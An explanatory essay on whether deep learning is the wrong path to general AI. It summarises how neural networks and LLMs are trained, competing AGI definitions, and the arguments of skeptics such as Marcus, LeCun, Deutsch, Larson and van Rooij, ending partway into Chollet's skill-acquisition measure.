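# Is Deep Learning the Wrong Approach to General AI, and What Would Follow If Researchers Decided It Was?

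## What is being disputed

Deep learning is the method behind almost all of today's leading AI systems. Engineers build a network with many layers of adjustable numbers, set those numbers at random, and have a computer adjust them step by step to reduce the network's errors. Several of the companies that have spent most on this method expect it to lead, perhaps with some further inventions, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including learning new work by itself. Others doubt this, though they may still think AI is very dangerous. Some of these skeptics think that the large language model (LLM), the best-known product of deep learning, is a dead end, and a few expect AGI to contain no deep learning at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues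 (2026), calls the choice between scaling up present methods and finding new ones "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

### How a language model is made

A neural network performs many simple calculations, arranged in layers. Each layer is made up of units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, applies one more simple operation to the sum and passes the result on. The weights start out random, so an untrained network produces meaningless output.

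Training repeats one loop. The network receives an example, say a photograph, and produces a guess about what is in it. A formula measures how far the guess lies from the right answer; this measure is the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

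new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that after enough rounds of training, the first layers of an image network may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or whole objects. The network learns these detectors during training, whereas in the older tradition of symbolic AI, programmers wrote the rules by hand.

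An LLM goes through the same loop with text. The network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, next token, which may be a piece of a word). The correction then raises the probability of the word that actually came next. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most LLMs are transformers, a design whose "attention" mechanism lets the network give more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the word it is processing.

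A pre-trained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. In one version, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts its weights toward answers that people prefer. In another, a computer checks the answers, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right. Developers have used automatic checking to train models that write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, with large gains in mathematics and programming. Much human work can't be checked this way, and a good part of the dispute is about how much that matters.

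Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (weights) with broadly the same method. Its appeal rests on an empirical regularity called the scaling laws. The loss is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the computing power spent on training, so every doubling of C cuts the loss by the same fraction. If a is 0.05, for illustration, each doubling removes about 3.4 percent of the loss, and halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the computing power. Optimists can point out that this relationship has held over several orders of magnitude, while skeptics can point out that improving models this way is very expensive. So far developers have paid for it. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for the leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam for LLMs, rose from about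 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024.

The word's meaning has become less clear, though. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from further training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used, and less from size alone. Both camps can claim reasoning models, either as the old method with the computing power used elsewhere or as a new method. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) asks where the field would be now if researchers had declared three years earlier that they needed nothing else, and quotes John Schulman, a leading researcher: "it's hard to know what we need."

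### What would count as AGI

Settling whether deep learning leads to AGI requires some idea of what AGI is, and there is no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from twenty years ago that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature. Sarma and colleagues list eight current definitions of AGI or related concepts. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions require AI that can automate nearly all AI research, or AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

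Forecasts for general AI differ by decades depending on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Part of this 69-year gap comes from wording, since the two questions describe overlapping things.

Companies have reasons to prefer particular definitions of AGI. The paper on definitional alignment describes the working definitions at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as tailored to each laboratory's roadmap. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI.

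*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and assigns ten points to each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The zeros reflect a lack of continual learning, which is the ability to learn lastingly from experience while in use, without a separate training run. The equal weights are a choice, and different weights would give different totals. Still, the paper was co-written by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised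 it for years, which shows that people who disagree about how to reach AGI can agree on what it is.

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that a test score measures skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. On this view, intelligence is closer to sample efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs to pick up something new. A machine could therefore pass every existing exam and still fall short of general intelligence.

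As of December 2026, LLMs score near the maximum on many of the tests that researchers built for them. *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, among others, worries about this. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's LLM Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the communities around the proof-checking language Lean verified the result, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Robots still cannot match an untrained child at ordinary physical tasks.

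Yann LeCun, another of deep learning's pioneers and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, made that last complaint. Elon Musk had greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in twenty hours, while no car yet drives itself everywhere despite billions of hours of data. One user answered that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it was AGI, because AGI would not have needed a gifted mathematician to guide the work for months. Musk and LeCun do not disagree about what Claude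 did, but Musk was judging AI by its highest achievement and LeCun by how fast it learns and how well it copes with the physical world.

### Four claims and one family tree

A paradigm is the shared method on which most of a field's researchers build. "Deep learning is the wrong paradigm" can mean several things, and the essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a piece from May, offers a good way to tell them apart. Alexander lays out the discoveries behind today's LLMs as an evolutionary tree and asks which common ancestor AGI will share with them:

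- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of units
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer, and with it the LLM
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and chatbots
- 2024: chains of thought, and more computing at the time of use

The further back the common ancestor, the more of the field's work AGI will have to do without.

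The mildest claim is that LLMs need additions. On this view, AGI will descend from the 2024 models after a few more additions. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, talks this way. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* summarises a late 2025 appearance on the company's podcast in which he named continual learning and world models among the missing pieces. A world model is an internal model of how things behave, which a system can use to predict what its actions will do. Hassabis also says half of DeepMind's effort goes into scaling. It is a stretch to call any of this a rejection of the paradigm.

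LeCun makes a stronger claim, that LLMs are the wrong kind of neural network. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he calls LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI. The design he proposed in 2022 learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, instead of generating the next word. It is still deep learning by any ordinary definition. On this view, the wrong turn on the tree came in 2017, and everything up to 2010 was sound.

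Marcus goes further. LeCun thinks the right kind of deep learning could be enough, but Marcus holds that any kind must be combined with something non-neural. Such hybrids, called neurosymbolic AI, combine neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. Alexander also places the point where Marcus thinks the field went wrong at the transformer, but the tree fits Marcus's view poorly because a hybrid descends partly from symbolic AI, which is missing from the list. Neither Marcus nor LeCun thinks much of the other's solution, and Scientific American reported that LeCun, while still at Meta, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

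The hybrid claim is hard to test because it is unclear which systems count as hybrids. When Alexander once offered Marcus a bet about "deep learning based" models, Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that the phrase was too vague, since it might cover any hybrid with deep learning as one component. The objection is fair, but the same vagueness affects the hybrid claim. Marcus counts AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as neurosymbolic, while many people would call it a triumph of deep learning. An LLM that writes a program, runs it and reads off the answer could also be classified either way, so if such a system reached AGI, both sides could say that they had been right.

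The most radical claim is that deep learning has no part in AGI. *For the Record* (2023), a short pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from the weeks after ChatGPT's release, sets out this claim most plainly. Its rule of thumb defines deep learning as a system with at least millions of parameters, which start out random, are arranged in largely uniform layers, and are updated by a simple algorithm such as backpropagation. The post's weak thesis is that such systems, including future designs, will not be sufficient for superintelligence. Its strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will not use deep learning even as a component, so it would be refuted if that system used a few such layers to process camera images.

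This puts the wrong turn at 2010 or earlier. How much earlier depends on the replacement. A brain-like network that learned by a quite different rule would still share the 1950s ancestor with LLMs, while a machine made of explicit programs would share nothing with them. Alexander finds both unlikely, because the human brain is a neural network with general intelligence, so AGI will very likely use neural networks too, and because deep learning looks like a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. The first reason is much stronger than the second, as Alexander partly concedes by granting that deep learning "isn't exactly analogous to the brain".

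The post is also about superintelligence. Its author chose that word because people argue endlessly over what "AGI" means, but nobody would dispute that a machine that built a shell around a star was superintelligent. One commenter replied that AGI would probably come first and then do the inventing itself. If so, the strong thesis could be true even if deep learning produced AGI, because AGI could then invent a different approach that led to superintelligence.

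Alexander drew the tree to argue that a wrong turn made long ago need not mean a long wait, since even a discovery as large as deep learning has, by a rough rule of thumb, a one-in-four chance of being made within five years.

### Truth, consensus and candour

Whether any of the four claims is true is a separate question from what would happen if most researchers and investors came to believe one of them. The second question is about people and money, and it can be answered without settling the first. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Scaling at that price will continue only while the people paying for it expect a return.

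Suppose the claim is false, and deep learning would have led to AGI, but investors decide otherwise. Growth in computing power slows or stops, and a method that would have worked stays unfinished. The mistake would also be hard to discover. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence on the question to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and a field that had given up on deep learning would not pay for them. Investors could also turn away for reasons that aren't scientific. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit and public backlash, alongside a technical plateau, among the things that could bring on another "AI winter", a long slump in research.

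People can also have too much faith in LLMs. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus complained that venture capitalists want to invest only in LLMs, that there is "no oxygen left for anything else", and that much of this is "crowd psychology". Marcus has a stake in the matter, since he openly wants the next trillion dollars to go to hybrids, as he writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, but the companies backing LLMs have a larger one. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms making the biggest investments are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other.

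Skeptics of deep learning also have to decide whether to say what they think. Someone who wants AGI soon and is sure that the field is at a dead end has good reason to say so publicly, because they believe each year of spending on LLMs is wasted. Someone equally sure, who fears that AGI would be a catastrophe, might prefer that the field continue with LLMs as long as possible, and might even be tempted to encourage it. Both also have to consider that they may be wrong about deep learning. If they are wrong and persuade people anyway, they will probably delay AGI, which the second person wants and the first does not.

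## The position that deep learning has no part in general intelligence

The clearest statement of this position is *For the Record*, an anonymous post that makes a prediction without arguing for it and says it will not try to convince anybody. Only its strong thesis rules out deep learning altogether, since the weak thesis, that deep learning will not be enough for superintelligence, leaves room for hybrids.

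By the author's criteria, the strong thesis would be false if the superintelligence had as a component even an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data into a short code and rebuilds them from it. Using computer chips that engineers designed with the help of deep learning would not refute it. That exemption is reasonable for chips, but it isn't obvious where it stops. If an LLM did most of the research behind a superintelligence of some other kind, the strong thesis would still technically hold. One commenter thought the key question was whether an AI built by machine learning can build its own successor. Another thought it more useful to make predictions about the point of no return, which probably comes well before superintelligence.

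Other commenters wanted probabilities. One put the chance that the strong thesis is true below 15 percent, and added that an author who put it at 50 percent would not be far from that view, while 95 percent would seem "really wild". The same commenter could not judge the weak thesis without knowing how much besides deep learning the system may contain and whether it must be a single network. Another reader held the reverse of the strong thesis, that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, because any such system must adjust a large network of interactions, though not necessarily by backpropagation. This definition of deep learning is so broad that almost any intelligent system would meet it.

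The post makes a prediction that could turn out to be clearly wrong, but it doesn't explain why deep learning should have no part at all in general intelligence. The available arguments mostly support a weaker claim.

### Explanation and prediction

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who devised the first formal model of a quantum computer, thinks that AGI is possible but that LLMs are no step toward it. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that people extract theories from observations. Popper thought knowledge grows much as species evolve, with people making guesses and then weeding out the bad ones through criticism and experiment. Deutsch adds that the good guesses are explanations that are hard to vary. A myth that winter comes because a goddess is sad is easy to vary, since a different goddess would work just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation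 of the seasons because changing its details would ruin it.

Training a neural network requires a measure of error that somebody has fixed beforehand. In LLM pre-training, that measure depends on the word that actually came next. No such measure exists for creating an explanation, because nobody yet knows what the answer looks like, and often nobody has settled what the question is. In a 2025 podcast, Sana's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch contrasted adding 357 to 753, which he called mindless, with gardening. A gardener has no fixed idea of the finished garden and keeps conjecturing what it should be while working on it. Deutsch thinks even learning a language works this way. Learners guess what other people mean from clues in their behaviour, so everybody ends up with a slightly different version of the same language.

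Deutsch concludes that AGI needs a kind of program that nobody understands even in principle, and that better LLMs bring it no closer. The summary of his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* states, "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." But he told the podcast's hosts that LLMs help him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in "a great direction", though one "almost the opposite" of AGI's.

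A LessWrong reader gave a good reply to *Creative blocks*, an essay in which Deutsch made the same case, arguing that creativity must be some form of search and that experience with similar problems makes the search more efficient. Popper's own account supports this reply, since conjecture and refutation amounts to producing candidates and throwing out the bad ones, and a neural network can produce candidates. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself and found moves that no one had seen before, as Sublime (2024) recounts in *The AI Race*. Deutsch can answer that the rules of Go fix in advance what winning is. He could say the same of the AI proofs of 2026, where people mostly chose the problems. But this narrows the disagreement to whether a machine can choose its own problems, and it's much less clear that deep learning could never do that.

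Deutsch has come close to conceding as much. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a public conversation on 24 September 2025. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* describes a test Altman proposed, in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch said that this would convince him. GPT-8 would presumably be a deep learning system, so his answer implies that the question is open to evidence. The answer is also hard to reconcile with what he told the podcast, where he said that the first sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, and that no machine could supply it. If GPT-8 could pass Altman's test, general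 intelligence might arrive before anybody had the theory.

Deutsch's view of existing systems had not softened by the end of 2025. *David Deutsch* (Colwell, 2025), a Spectator interview from that December, quotes him as saying that the field is "nowhere near" AGI and that existing LLMs are not the way to get there. The interview came before the mathematical results of 2026.

Even if Deutsch is right, it doesn't follow that deep learning has no part in general intelligence. A machine that creates explanations still has to see and hear. *Applying Deutsch’s concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) accepts much of his argument and calls the ability to produce explanations a "second system", which researchers must learn to replicate. That leaves room for deep learning as an obvious candidate for the first system.

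### Abduction

Erik Larson, who works on the processing of language by computers, reached a similar conclusion through logic in a 2021 book, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. The argument rests on a distinction between three kinds of inference, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
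- Induction: these beans are from this bag, and these beans are white, so all the beans in this bag are white.
- Abduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so these beans are from this bag.

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. Abduction is a guess at what would explain the facts, and the beans may have come from somewhere else. They could have come from endlessly many other places, yet people routinely pick a sensible hypothesis from such endless possibilities, as when they see an empty driveway and conclude that the neighbours are at work.

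Larson argues that the old symbolic AI used deduction, while machine learning uses induction because it generalises from examples. No amount of either, he says, produces abduction. But in his view, ordinary understanding, including the understanding of everyday language, depends on abduction, and nobody knows how to program it. He concludes that neither approach leads to AGI, even if the two are combined.

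The argument's weak step is its inference from how a machine learns to what it can do afterwards. Training picks a network's weights by generalising from examples, but the trained network may compute something quite different. Natural selection doesn't reason, yet it produced animals capable of abduction, which is inferring what would explain the evidence. A network trained to predict the diagnosis at the end of a patient's notes will make fewer errors if it can infer which disease would explain the symptoms. Researchers would have to test networks to find out whether they learn to do this.

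AI has now passed some of the tests that Larson proposed. The 2021 book presented a set of hard questions about language as notorious challenges for AI. In *After AI*, a 2026 essay, Larson grants that Anthropic's models went on to answer them "impressively", and calls the progress in language a quantum jump. The result is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic had also ingested the book, and Larson has joined a class action against the company over this. Larson doesn't use this as an excuse, but now objects that the advance taught researchers nothing about how people solve problems, and that human intelligence is "not like a frontier model". This may well be true, but it is a claim about people, and it doesn't limit what a machine built differently could do. Larson hasn't fully recanted, and has another book on the limits of current systems due in January.

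### What imitation reveals

A forum author who posts as cveres takes a different line and tries to remove the main reason for optimism. *My argument against AGI* was an entry for a 2022 prize on the future of AI, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Symbolic AI assumed that human thought works by symbols and rules, and it failed.
2. Deep learning has no such rules, and it succeeds, for example at translation. Its advocates conclude that human language doesn't run on rules either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, called machine translation the last nail in symbolic AI's coffin.
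3. The advocates add that the brain is a neural network too, so deep learning will go much further than symbolic AI did.
4. But deep learning also writes correct Python. By the reasoning in step 2, the programming language Python doesn't run on rules. It plainly does, because people wrote the rules down.
5. So success at a task reveals nothing about how the original works, and step 3 loses its support.

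cveres turns the same reasoning on hybrids. Many experts admit that deep learning needs some system for handling symbols, but they want a new kind, and their ground for rejecting the old kind is the inference that Python has just refuted. Only "faith and marketing" then remain as reasons to expect AGI from deep learning, with or without a partner. Networks can mimic a symbol system that yields plenty of examples, cveres wrote, but they struggle at tasks such as planning, where examples are scarce.

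The Python example is sound. A network's fluency in Python is no evidence of how Python is organised, and likewise its fluency in English settles little about how people produce English. But this removes only one reason for thinking that deep learning will succeed, and doesn't show that it will fail. Moreover, if performance is no evidence of the mechanism behind it, then a mechanism unlike the human one is no reason to expect poor performance. One commenter made this point by asking only that the machine show intelligence comparable to a human's, by whatever means.

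Another commenter asked why the argument wouldn't apply to brains, which are also bundles of neurons with no visible symbols. cveres replied that artificial networks can represent symbolic computation, that early ones did, and that he or she would support attempts to make modern ones do it, but that the field was "nowhere near that". The argument had started as one of principle but was now a forecast, which is four years old. Since then, developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning with automatic checking, which needs a way to recognise a good answer but doesn't require a large stock of examples.

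### The claim of mathematical proof

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that machines cannot learn human-like thinking. Such a proof would make the rest of this debate irrelevant. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists, but claim that nobody can find it by learning from human behaviour in any realistic amount of time.

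They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as needed from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. A string of n zeros and ones encodes the situation, so n measures how complex situations can be. For each situation, some set B_s of all the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. Ingenia's computer has room for a program of size K at most. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of that size or smaller such that

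Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a blind guess would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If one of two possible behaviours is human-like, then with n = 100 and d = 2, a program that was right 50.01 percent of the time would pass. Ingenia only needs to find such a program with a probability that isn't negligible.

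Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar low on purpose. They also give Ingenia error-free data and the use of any learning method, including those not yet invented. They reason that if the task is hopeless under these conditions, it must be hopeless in real life.

To show that it is hopeless, they link it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and must say which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either an efficient program of size k or less predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The last term shrinks faster than any 1/n^d, so in the second case no program of that size does much better than a coin toss. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem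 is NP-hard. A fast method for it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, would give fast methods for an enormous family of other problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and feed the samples to M.
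3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M will eventually produce a program that does better than chance, and if none exists, it can't. M would therefore quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so M doesn't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that stops resembling people under rigorous tests. They say engineers also couldn't build perception, language and reasoning separately and join them up, because that would be a fast method too.

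Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. M only had to learn from human behaviour, but the data in the puzzle can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, and may look nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle's data, so there is no contradiction. In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues do require M to learn "regardless of the distribution", but this is a far stronger demand than the one in their main text. Researchers in the field have known since the 1980s that no method can learn everything.

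Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out tasks that neural networks can learn. Every step still goes through if human-like behaviour is replaced with recognising the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. The proof would equally rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in leanings toward some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, lean toward the patterns found in photographs. The proof doesn't rule out a method that leans toward the patterns in human behaviour.

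Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that no machine can learn certain human behaviours, since people can carry out procedures whose results look random from outside, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do this with pen and paper, and learning may become easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out the steps or the key, the task may be impossible, but it is also unimportant, because nobody needs an AGI to guess a secret key. A full repair would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, and anyone who had that would already be well on the way to building AGI.

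Guerzhoy claims only that the proof fails, not that human thinking is learnable. That seems right, and the question remains open. Even a sound proof would have applied only to machines that behave like people. AGI in the usual sense has to do the work people do, but not necessarily in the same way. For example, a machine's proof of a theorem can be correct even if a human wouldn't have written it that way.

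### What the brain shows

Scott Alexander expected AGI to use neural networks partly because the human brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent. Anyone who thinks that no network could be generally intelligent has to answer this argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, answer it by denying that computers can model the brain's behaviour at all. They hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, because intelligence arises in complex systems that no model we can produce will capture, with or without computers. They add that the environments in which people think are non-ergodic, which means roughly that even a very long record of the past is not a reliable guide to the future.

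In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith rejected two replies. The first is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The second is the rapid rise in test scores, which they attribute partly to test questions leaking into training data and to developers optimising for the tests. This is a fair worry about exams, but it doesn't explain how an AI could prove a theorem that nobody had proved before.

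Deutsch takes the opposite view of the brain. In the podcast he argued that a person can imitate a universal computer by doing mental arithmetic, and that no kind of computation is more powerful. A brain and the computers running a chess program or an LLM are therefore equal as hardware and differ only in the program they run. If so, the fact that brains are made of neurons is little evidence of whether today's neural networks are on the right track. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-president and one of the hosts, objected that engineers had roughly copied the neuron and got something whose output looks human, so surely the simplest explanation was that it does what we do. Deutsch replied that much of what people do is applying or remembering what they already know, so a machine can match a lot of human output without creating any knowledge.

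The brain shows that a network can be generally intelligent, but not that deep learning will produce such a network. The rule of thumb in *For the Record* requires random starting numbers and a simple algorithm such as backpropagation. A baby's brain doesn't start out random, since genes shape much of its wiring, and cveres calls backpropagation completely implausible as biology. A defender of the strong thesis can therefore accept that the brain is a neural network and still deny that it is an example of deep learning. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to learn the way the brain's cortex does, likewise takes the brain as evidence for neural networks but not for LLMs.

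The two kinds of network have learned at different speeds. Sublime calculates that AlphaGo Zero's 196 million practice games would take about 44,750 years to play at two hours each. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had the equivalent of 200 years of practice and beat top professionals. Yet at first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew, while even weak human players can easily handle a new map. Sublime concludes that current deep learning is a poor basis for AGI. However, these programs date from 2017 and 2019, so they show how differently machines learned then but don't establish a limit for later programs.

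The evolution of the brain is also a problem for Deutsch, who wants a theory of general intelligence before anyone tries to build one. Evolution varied brains blindly and kept what worked, and it eventually produced creatures that invent explanations. Deutsch himself thinks that this ability evolved for another purpose, to let people pick up each other's ideas, and that they hardly used it to improve anything for hundreds of thousands of years. If a blind process could produce the right program while selecting for something else, training a network to predict text might produce it too. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and countless animals, and nobody knows how much of that a training run would have to make up for.

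## The position that deep learning needs a non-neural partner

Gary Marcus wants to keep neural networks and join them to something that works by rules. The fullest statement of the case comes from Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, an essay that treats the method as "one tool among many", like a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and pliers. It lists ten limits of deep learning as it then stood:

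1. It needs huge numbers of examples.
2. What it learns transfers poorly to slightly different situations.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with inferences that go beyond what a text states.
5. Nobody can easily see why a network gives a particular answer.
6. It makes little use of what people already know, such as Newton's laws.
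7. It doesn't separate causes from correlations.
8. It works best in a world that doesn't change.
9. Small changes to the input can fool it, so nobody can fully trust its answers.
10. Engineers find it hard to build reliable larger systems out of it.

Opacity, unreliability and awkward engineering matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use a network, but a system could have all three faults and still be generally intelligent, as people are. The other seven limits concern general intelligence. Marcus traces many of them to one weakness, which shows up in a very simple experiment.

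### The even numbers

In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to output the same number they were given. Each network had one input unit and one output unit for each binary digit. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers. They copied some even numbers that they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number. For example, a network given 15 would answer 14.

The network failed because of how backpropagation works. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was off throughout training. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the signal coming through that weight, and the signal from the last input unit was always 0, so the weights leading out of it kept their random starting values. The last output unit, meanwhile, learned to stay off. Given 15 (1111 in binary), the network produced 14 (1110). Adding units and layers made no difference.

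A person who saw the same examples would probably guess the rule "the output equals the input". That rule contains a variable, which can stand for any number, including odd ones. For the same reason, the equation f = ma works for masses that nobody has weighed. Marcus calls this use of variables and rules symbol manipulation. He argues that networks without it can interpolate between the examples in their "training space" but can't extrapolate beyond that space.

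Neural networks also have trouble with new combinations of known parts. Someone who hears "John pilked a football to Mary" knows that "Eliza pilked the ball to Alec" is also a sentence, because any name can fill the slots that the names occupy. A network that has only linked particular words to each other has no such slots, so it needs to have seen a similar sentence. Marcus cites a 2017 test by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, in which the language networks of the time did well on sentences close to their training examples but failed "spectacularly" when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically. A DeepMind network that played the brick-breaking game Breakout also failed after researchers moved the paddle up a little or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

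In the hybrid that Marcus proposed, a neural network handles perception, turning pixels or sounds into objects and words, and a symbolic system reasons about them with explicit variables and rules. Marcus cites as evidence a 2026 Tufts University study on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack piece by piece without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. A network joined to a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus would predict these results, but the purely neural models were of a type that steers robots directly from camera images, so the study is little evidence about an LLM that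 can write and run a short program for the puzzle.

### Which limits have gone

Many of the 2018 examples now look dated. Marcus observed that a person who learns that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can immediately say who has one, and that deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. He thought deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. A current LLM can do all of this, and can also tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary", his example of a nuance that networks missed. In language, at least, the complaints about hierarchy, inference and common knowledge no longer hold.

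The record on the other complaints is more mixed. An LLM can learn a new word from one sentence in its prompt, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. It also lacks continual learning, which is a handicap in a changing world. Trust is still a problem even with the most capable models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from November 2026, Zvi describes OpenAI's newest model as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what the user wanted.

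Marcus can accept the gains and keep his theory. He had already granted in his 2018 essay that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". Developers have since trained networks on a large part of everything people have written, which brings most ordinary questions inside the training space. On his account, networks still can't extrapolate, but fewer questions now require it. The rival account is that enough varied training taught them general rules. Both accounts predict success on familiar kinds of task, so telling them apart requires testing networks on new kinds.

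### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, who wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, has spent years designing such tasks. They rest on his distinction between skill and how efficiently a learner acquires it. A programmer can build openings into a chess program, for example, so a fair comparison of two players has to account for what each knew at the start. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills over a wide range of tasks, given equal prior knowledge and practice. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, applies this idea to machines. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

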